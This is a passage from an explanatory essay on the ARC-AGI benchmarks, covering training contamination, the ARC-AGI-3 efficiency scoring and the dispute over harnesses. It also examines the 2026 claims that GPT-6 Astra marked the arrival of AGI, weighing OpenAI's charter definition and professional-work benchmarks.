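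The foundation concludes that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model's training. This conclusion is convincing, but it doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of generated puzzles. The colour code appears in online discussions of the public puzzles, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages. The foundation says it can't tell whether the preparation was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 31% on ARC-AGI-2 without Poetiq's harness, so familiarity with the format wasn't enough for a high score.

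ARC-AGI kept the same format for six years, so developers knew what kind of puzzles to expect. Chollet had pointed out this risk in 2019. The foundation now recommends making private tasks systematically different from any public examples, so that practicing on those examples helps less.

The rise in scores is still meaningful. In March 2026, language models that answered without reasoning at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, although their training data presumably also included the public puzzles. ARC Prize argues that o3's result revealed a real change in AI, which later led to much better programming tools. The reasoning models' success in mathematics and programming supports this. Their ARC-AGI scores probably reflect both preparation and a greater ability to handle new problems, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

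### What the offline systems show about efficiency

In its review of the 2025 contest, the foundation wrote that better engineering could close the accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap required new scientific ideas. A year later, four teams had passed 85% without internet access and within the contest's computing limits.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model independently write programs that might reproduce the hidden rule, run them on the example grids and correct their mistakes. Another stage then inspects and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. According to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), that leaderboard uses the semi-private set.

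A contest run can take up to 12 hours and covers the 240 puzzles of the semi-private and private sets, so Frieder's system averages at most three minutes per puzzle, compared with about five for people. It also needs far less computing per puzzle than o3 did in its expensive run. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary improvements rather than a single new idea, which fits the foundation's view that accuracy was an engineering problem.

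However, a system that solves the puzzles with little computation doesn't necessarily learn efficiently, because the 12 hours don't include the training of the underlying model. One of Frieder's selected entries also had extra training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. In Chollet's terms, anything the model learned beforehand that is relevant to the puzzles counts as priors.

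Systems with little or no earlier training are more informative about learning. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, starts with random parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It learns from just a few pairs of grids, though its designers built some useful structure into the network. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics chip.

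Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on the puzzles, without web text or generated puzzles. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde thinks ARC-AGI-1 can still measure progress in learning from little data. The best commercial models score 98.5% on its semi-private puzzles, but Vakde's model, trained on only about a thousand puzzles, failed more than half of the public evaluation set.

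By 2026 a larger model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The 2025 winner scored lower, but on a different set of hidden puzzles. A model trained from scratch has no knowledge from general web text, but its developer can still train it on any number of generated puzzles.

Hand-written knowledge can also replace experience. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program they built without a neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the grids, guided by rules for recognising shapes and patterns. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per puzzle. AlexNot needs very little computing, but much of the relevant knowledge came from its designers.

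The winning 2026 systems therefore show that solving these puzzles no longer requires a large data centre during the test, but not that machines learn new rules from as little experience as people do.

### The critics' own threshold

Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at a task, but his tests produce an accuracy score. The 2026 rules count each answer as right or wrong, average the results and set a target of 85%. A score of 91.25% doesn't show how many puzzles a system practised on. The target is similar in form to the requirement of 90% on MMLU in Barnett's Metaculus question.

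Chollet's defence is that the puzzles were supposed to control for priors and experience, so the score didn't have to. This was a reasonable simplification in 2019, but it stopped working once developers could generate millions of practice puzzles. Two systems with the same score might then have had very different amounts of practice, so his own argument that training can produce skill now applies to his test.

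The foundation has also never claimed that a system becomes an AGI at 85%, so its target is not a threshold definition. But in 2024 it treated years of low scores as evidence that progress towards AGI had stalled. If low scores were evidence of a stall, the later rise is at least some evidence of progress.

Since the o3 result, ARC Prize has required costs to be reported alongside scores. This shows which systems reach their accuracy by using enormous amounts of computing during the test, but not how much training they had beforehand. A contest could go further and allow entrants to train only on the public puzzles, as Vakde chose to do. The organisers could enforce such a rule by retraining each entry themselves. They couldn't apply the rule to GPT-6.2 or Claude, because they can't retrain a commercial model or inspect everything it learned from.

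## ARC-AGI-3: counting the steps an AI needs to learn a new game

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By then, it believed that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on material resembling its older puzzles. The new test consists of 135 simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out what the buttons do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people who were also playing for the first time. The first two ARC-AGI tests recorded only whether an answer was right, so this is the foundation's first direct measurement of how efficiently a system learns.

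### How a game works

Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo their last move or click on a cell. The game waits for them between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial that a program pressing keys at random may sometimes finish, and later levels require players to combine what they learned earlier.

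Suppose the grid shows a blue L-shaped block, some grey walls and the outline of an L lying on its side. A player presses a key and the block moves up. A few moves later it touches a white cell and turns 90 degrees. The player might guess that the block has to match the outline before reaching it, and test the guess by going straight there. Someone who doesn't make the connection may wander for another hundred moves. The next level might require three turns. A player who has understood the white cell will finish it in far fewer moves than one who got through the first level by luck.

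In the older puzzles, the designers chose the examples and the solver knew what kind of answer to give. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the test, the games also require players to explore, identify a goal and plan a route to it. An AI model receives each grid as text. Its prompt explains how to submit a move, but otherwise tells it only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

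The games rely on the same kind of core knowledge as the puzzles, such as the idea that objects can block one another. They contain no words, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go", and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. The designers also ran programs that tried up to a million random moves, to check that nobody could pass the later levels by chance.

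The foundation published only 25 of the 135 games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its contest. The hidden games mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles. The foundation describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones in *ARC-AGI-3*, but as harder in the ARC Prize testing policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description better, although the public games may also have been in the model's training data.

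### How the score works

The foundation calls its score relative human action efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). An action is a key press, click or other input that affects the game. Thinking, writing notes and running calculations are free. For each level the AI completes, its score depends on the human baseline, *h*, and the number of actions the AI took, *a*:

Level score: *S* = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

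A level that the AI doesn't complete scores 0. The score for a game is an average in which each level's weight is its number, *l*, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1:

Game score: *E* = Σ(*l* × *S*) / Σ*l*

A game score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final RHAE is the plain average of the game scores.

For example, a game might have five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent might finish the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and never finish the other two.

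| Level | Weight | Actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **1.6875** |

The agent scores 1.6875/15, or 11.25%, although it completed 60% of the levels. If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 40%, the maximum for completing three levels out of five. If it had taken 40 actions on the first level and 10 on the third, it would have scored 23.75%, because the third level has more weight than the first.

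Because the ratio is squared, an agent that needs 20% more actions than the baseline scores 69% on that level, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio because a simple ratio would give 50% for taking twice as many actions, which it considered too generous. To save money, it also stops any agent that uses more than five times the human median number of actions on a level.

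The paper's formula for the maximum doesn't match its text. In the formula, the limit of 1.15 applies to *h* / *a* before squaring, so a level could earn up to 1.15², or about 132%. The text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both put the maximum at 115%, so that is probably the real rule. The limit affects how much an agent can make up for a slow level. If it earns the maximum on the first four levels of the game above, it can still score 100% for the game with up to 11 actions on the last level under the 115% limit, or up to 16 under the 132% limit.

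### The human baseline

To set the baseline, the foundation paid more than 450 members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and nobody played the same game twice.

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the "upper median" as the baseline. With four or five finishers, that is the third best. If ten people try a level and four complete it, in 12, 15, 20 and 40 actions, the baseline is 20, and the six who failed aren't counted. An AI that takes 20 actions scores 100% on the level by matching the third-best person out of ten.

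As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people completed each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Altogether, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI has estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

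In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers chose their method to get a striking result. momom2 argues that the scoring rules guarantee a high human score, penalize anything below it and don't show any performance above it. The contrast is misleading, because the figure for people counts games that somebody finished, while the figure for AI also depends on efficiency. The average person would score about 50% on the scale used for AI.

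But the scoring rules didn't create the gap. An agent earns at least about 4% for each level it finishes within the action limit. The best model in March scored 0.5%, so it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight. Without the penalty for slowness, it would have scored at most about 12.5%, though a higher action limit might have helped it finish a few more levels.

The foundation has changed these rules once. At launch, a level could earn at most 100%, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten players. On 14 April, the foundation switched the baseline to the median and raised the limit to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The old baseline partly measured luck, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route.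 Players who beat the baseline on nearly every level had also missed 100% because of a single slow level. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point, so it doesn't explain the much larger rises that followed.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. A much simpler system had scored 12.58% in a preview contest the previous summer, which used different games. It was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried as many of them as it could.

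*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (Rodionov, 2026) describes the failures ARC Prize found in 160 records of games played by the next generation of language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some games, the model noticed what an action did but didn't fit it into a correct rule for the whole game. In others, it mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning anything it could use on the next.

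Scores then rose very quickly. The table includes results with two kinds of harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during the test.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
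| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the pieces and planning moves. This is close to what the designers hoped for, since a player who has the right rules can plan a short route instead of searching for one.

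High scores on the older puzzles don't guarantee success at the games. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Either the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, or training on similar puzzles had raised the ARC-AGI-2 scores, or both.

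The foundation also ran a contest for systems that play without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using an open model on one graphics card for nine hours. The model tests its ideas about a game with a few moves at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files, which it can still read after its context window fills up.

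### The dispute over harnesses

The foundation originally wanted to test models with as little supporting software, known as a harness, as possible. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a harness can contain its designers' own understanding of the games. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made.

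Researchers, including a team at Duke University, built harnesses for three public games, and the foundation tested them on the others. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that gains from a specially designed harness don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The experiment also showed that a model could score zero on a game it could play well with different software.

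OpenAI took up this second point in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved an old problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games. OpenAI identified two causes in the official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

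OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, and thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder adds that the foundation may have tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's models already had. If so, the 30.2% for Claude Opus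 5 and the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol are not directly comparable.

In September the foundation began reporting two scores. One comes from its standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The other comes from the "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories.

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With OpenAI's features, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with these features even when reasoning effort was set to "none". Its score therefore depended far more on what it could remember than on how long it thought before each move. There should be little private reasoning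 to preserve at that setting, so the handling of long histories probably accounts for part of the difference between the standard harness and OpenAI's features.

TNW criticises how the results spread. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also argues that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW notes that any developer can use the same features, so customers can assemble that system too.

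The provider's harness gives the fairer score for comparing AI with people, though not necessarily for other comparisons. The people in San Francisco remembered why they had made each move, and a harness that preserves the model's reasoning puts it in a more similar position. The harness also contains no hints about the games. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly wanted to evaluate whole systems with their built-in tools.

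The standard harness is more useful for comparing models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with it, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra leads when models can use their providers' features. The standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what will matter later and write it down. Astra could do this only partly, since it lost 37 points when it had to rely on its own notes. However, OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so even a minimal harness may suit some companies' models better than others.

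Results from harnesses made for the test suggest that the July models were already more capable than their official scores indicated. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games with two Claude models, partly because they used the second model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

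Rodionov tested whether such elaborate methods are necessary. A simpler version asked the model only for a written description of the game, though the model could still run code. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, this version completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This supports OpenAI's complaint about the official harness. But Rodionov warns that the model came out after the public games. Nobody has tested his system on the hidden ones.

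### What a count of actions leaves out

An intelligent system could be efficient in its use of many things, including data, time, computing and risk. The foundation chose to count only actions because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines. In Chollet's theory, this count covers part of a system's experience, which is what it has to learn from the game itself. His formula also lowers a system's score for its priors, and RHAE doesn't. An agent that has practised on a million similar computer-generated games can therefore get the same RHAE score as one that has never played anything like them, although Chollet's formula would give the second agent a much higher score.

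In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation describes training on generated lookalike games as a form of overfitting and says that its official leaderboard should discount the gains as far as possible. It defends against this mainly by making the hidden games different from the public ones. But it cannot inspect a company's training data, and developers can generate practice games as well as puzzles. By September, all 25 public games had been available to developers for more than five months, and three of them for more than a year. This does not show that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

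Some contest entrants prepare openly. One of Frieder's selected entries switches after six hours to a version of the model given additional reinforcement learning using records of earlier play.

A model that practises on a million games and can then learn a truly different one in fewer actions than most people has gained a useful general skill. The San Francisco players also had decades of experience, very likely including video games. But it is hard to know how different the hidden games are from those a model may have practised on. The foundation checked the hidden games against existing video games and against one another, but it couldn't check them against a company's private training data.

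RHAE also doesn't count computation. If an agent writes a program that imitates the game, tries thousands of moves in it and then presses a single key in the real game, RHAE counts one action. This is consistent with Chollet's formula, which measures information and has no term for computation. But a reader who takes "efficiency" to include time or money could easily misread the score.

The foundation therefore publishes the cost of each run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. Human players cost about $14 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The foundation's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all of Astra's published runs at medium effort or above exceeded that limit.

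Cost still depends partly on action efficiency, because the model has to process the game again for every additional action. With the standard harness, Astra's run at medium effort cost $48,090, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,098 because it needed fewer actions.

Whether actions are the right thing to count depends on the situation. A robot in a kitchen can break something with each wrong move, and a chemist may wait a week for an experiment's result. In such cases it makes sense to use a lot of computation to save one action. But a programmer testing a small change can try a hundred versions in a minute, so a system that thinks for an hour to avoid a second attempt would waste time and computation.

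### Whether the foundation is moving the goalposts

In 2024 OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet said o3 was not an AGI. ARC-AGI-2 appeared three months later. By the summer of 2026 models had passed 85% on that as well, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize responded, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and is now working on a fourth test. A critic could reasonably suspect that no result would satisfy ARC Prize. Scientific American made a similar complaint, that people redefine intelligence whenever AI improves.

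The timing of the tests weakens this charge, because the designers were preparing each new test well before AI systems had mastered the old one. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2021, when the best programs could solve about a fifth of the original private puzzles. The foundation opened the preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, and the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored only 24%.

The foundation answers that it measures a "residual gap" between current AI and human-level intelligence, and that this gap is bound to move as AI improves. Changing the test to follow the gap doesn't change the foundation's definition of AGI. That definition covers every skill that people can learn, so success at one kind of game can't show that an AI has met it. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and a definite end. Running a shop is different, because customers change their minds and the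 work has no set end. Like the puzzles, the games don't test long-term memory.

Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, took the same position in September, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had been firmer in the spring, when scores were low. It published its records of human play with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." As with ARC-AGI-1, it is consistent to treat failure as conclusive and success as inconclusive. But tests interpreted this way can only produce evidence against AGI, so they need a stated end point.

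Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, how quickly AI systems pass each test is evidence of how close AGI is. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. The last figure depends on accepting the provider's harness, since the best score with the standard harness was only 81.2% in December. Even so, the trend suggests that such tasks are becoming harder to find.

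Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks will address what the organisers call the "invention gap" by requiring new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had also mentioned open-ended innovation and self-improving AI as possible subjects for future tests.

This plan could strengthen the charge of moving the goalposts. Chollet's end point concerns tasks that ordinary people find easy, and most people rarely invent anything new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 required such inventions, a low score would be as hard to interpret as failure at Hassabis's 1911 test on general relativity. The foundation can avoid this by again recruiting untrained members of the public and keeping only the tasks they can do.

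## The September 2026 claim that AGI had arrived

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the day of its release, 3 September 2026, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within a week, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had announced that AGI was here. AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

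### The statements and the replies

At the briefing, Brockman said people might look back in a few years and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he also said it had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. He was more direct in an interview quoted by AGI Society: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

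Horne's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself did not officially call Astra an AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

Other OpenAI executives gave different answers. Huxiu reports that about a week earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told TIME magazine that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but that he expected it to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there, although there is no agreed scale for measuring this. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that draws on The Guardian's coverage, reports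 that Altman told a podcast days before the launch that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an irrelevant marketing term.

Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported Huang's statement on 8 September. According to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, Huang made it in a post on X that also mentioned the Nvidia hardware OpenAI had used to train Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that it was his second such declaration of the year. Huang could be right, but his statement is weak evidence because he had a commercial reason to praise Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

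Gary Marcus replied to Huang that he thought no AI had completed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel's first complaint is not very damaging, because a machine that could do everything he can do would meet most definitions of AGI.

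Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, because predicting text requires knowledge of the world. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, but he argues that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. If he is right, Astra is an AGI, but so were far weaker models, and September 2026 was not a turning point.

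### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Forlini paraphrases this as *all* economically valuable work, which would be a much higher standard.

"Most" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to workers, hours or money. Suppose an economy has 60 people who cook, build and care for others, earning $30,000 each, and 40 who work at computers, earning $80,000 each. A system that outperforms all the computer workers covers 40% of workers but 64% of wages, so it meets the definition if "most" refers to money but not if it refers to workers.

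The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialised products might qualify even if none of them was general. It doesn't exclude physical work, which is optional in the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues.

The charter commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit all of humanity. Huxiu describes the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract as protecting that commitment, because declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. The original contract never clearly defined AGI, but the $100 billion profit test at least set a numerical threshold.

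In February 2026, the companies announced that the contract's definition of AGI and the plan for an independent panel still stood. Two months later they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates, including 2030 for the end of revenue sharing. By September 2026, a formal declaration of AGI would have had no effect on the contract, whereas a year earlier it could have started a dispute over billions of dollars, so Brockman could treat the question lightly.

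A profit test is easy to check but is a poor measure of ability. If two companies had identical models, one with no competitors might earn $100 billion while the other, caught in a price war, earned nothing. Software that could only design one class of successful drugs might also earn a fortune. Microsoft's income from the partnership was only loosely connected to intelligence. According to Huxiu, it took in about $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, of which $23 billion came from selling computing power.

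### Judging a system by its work

The charter's definition, unlike the profit test, is about what a system can do. It avoids some of the objections to test scores because it refers to the work people want done, not a proxy for it. Chollet accepts measuring skill when the skill itself is the goal. Contamination matters less, since next year's invoices and customers can't be in the training data. A developer also can't easily pick favourable tasks if the standard is most of the work in the economy.

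The same breadth makes the definition very hard to apply. Somebody would have to compare machines with people in thousands of occupations and decide how much supervision to allow, what quality to require and whether to count cost. Aguilera Briones says the definition is measurable in principle, but that measuring it would be an enormous and contested exercise.

Evaluators must also decide whether a system has to be doing the work already or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues would count ability without deployment, and some forecasters ask whether AI could feasibly do the work. But the practical way to show that a system could do the work is to test it on a sample of tasks, which raises the same questions about sampling, practice and validity that apply to benchmarks.

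Automation also changes which work is valuable. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, and a definition based on current wages gives less weight to the machines' ability to do it. The charter sets no baseline date, but one version used in forecasting avoids this problem by requiring that an AGI be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

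### Benchmarks of professional work

Early users of Astra described work that earlier models could not have finished. Huxiu reports that Ethan Mollick, who had access before the release, found it could work on a single job for days. In one playful example, it built a website where visitors can walk through the Library of Alexandria of around 250 BC, read the scrolls and compare theories of how the library declined. The project combined programming, historical research, design, storytelling and organising a lot of material.

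OpenAI published a comparison in which Astra and an earlier model each had to make a job-search website for someone changing careers. The earlier model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. A good employee would ask too, because a wrong guess would waste the work that followed.

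But almost all of these examples come from people with early access or ties to OpenAI, who could choose what to show. Benchmarks are more systematic, though OpenAI reported the following scores itself:

- *OSWorld 2.0* (72.6%) tests whether a system can operate a computer, for example by editing files and changing settings in ordinary programs.
- *Agents' Last Exam* (59.3%) consists of long professional tasks that the system has to carry out by itself.
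- *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (57.9%) tests technical work through typed commands, such as repairing software.
- *AutomationBench* (41.4%) tests business processes that involve several applications, such as taking an order from an email and entering it in other systems.

Astra's scores on these tests can't be compared directly with its 97.6% on the hardest section of FrontierMath, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. The lower scores may only mean that the designers chose difficult tasks. The charter also requires a system to outperform people, and none of the four percentages comes with a human result for comparison. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would beat skilled office workers if they averaged 35% under the same conditions, but it would be far behind if they averaged 95%.

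A score of 59.3% also doesn't mean that Astra can do 59.3% of jobs, because most jobs combine many tasks and a worker usually has to get nearly all of them right. A system with a 41.4% chance of completing each business process has about a 1% chance of completing five in a row, if the outcomes are independent. An employer could still use it for the processes it handles well and have a person check the rest. That would be valuable but would fall short of the autonomy in OpenAI's definition.

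These scores are for the September model. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, so the best systems of December 2026 would probably score higher.

### How long a task Astra can finish

The research organisation METR takes a different approach, which AGI Society includes among the proposed measures of general intelligence. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI attempt them. The AI usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length here means the time a person would need, not how long the AI runs.

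Huxiu gives two such figures for Astra: 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. If they lie on the kind of curve METR uses, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is:

P(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t* / 720)^0.59]

Here 720 minutes is the length at 50%, and the exponent 0.59 makes the curve pass through 80% at 70 minutes. The curve also gives rough estimates for stricter requirements.

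| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 18 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 19 seconds |

The last two rows go beyond the reported figures, and the 99% row could be especially far off. But the general pattern matters for the charter's definition. A programmer who can run a program to see whether it works may be happy with success half the time, because a failed attempt does little harm. A bank that sends payments can't accept that failure rate. On the same curve, Astra would complete about a third of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, which is remarkable for a machine but would be too low a success rate for most employees.

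People also fail at long tasks, so a fair comparison would need a similar curve for people. METR's measure also doesn't show whether a system can learn an unfamiliar job, because the tasks may resemble those the system practised in training.

### A shop, the job market and interest rates

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin, but it is more relevant to the charter's question. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved employees' leave requests without thinking, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Nearly all of that was before Astra's release, so the losses are evidence about earlier models. Many human shopkeepers also lose money at first, but the failures Huxiu describes were lapses of ordinary judgment, which benchmarks of separate tasks may not reveal.

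Employment figures show that AI is affecting jobs, but not that machines can do most work. A European Central Bank survey found that companies making heavy use of AI were more likely to add staff, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both results are consistent with AI taking over some of junior workers' tasks and making other workers more productive.

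Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports on another indicator, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). Economists expect them to rise if people believe that AI is about to cause explosive growth. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. In the simplest textbook model, the real rate is *r* = *ρ* + *γg*, where *g* is expected growth in consumption, *ρ* is how impatient people are, and *γ* is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise the real rate from 3% to 11%.

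Markets did not react to Huang's declaration, which suggests that investors did not expect explosive growth. They could still have believed Astra was an AGI, for example because they thought regulation, energy or slow adoption would limit its effects. They might also have been mistaken.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

On 10 September, AGI Society, which represents the research community that first adopted the term, compared Astra with decades of proposals for testing general intelligence. It concluded that no test is generally accepted. Several of the older ones ask for things that few current benchmarks cover:

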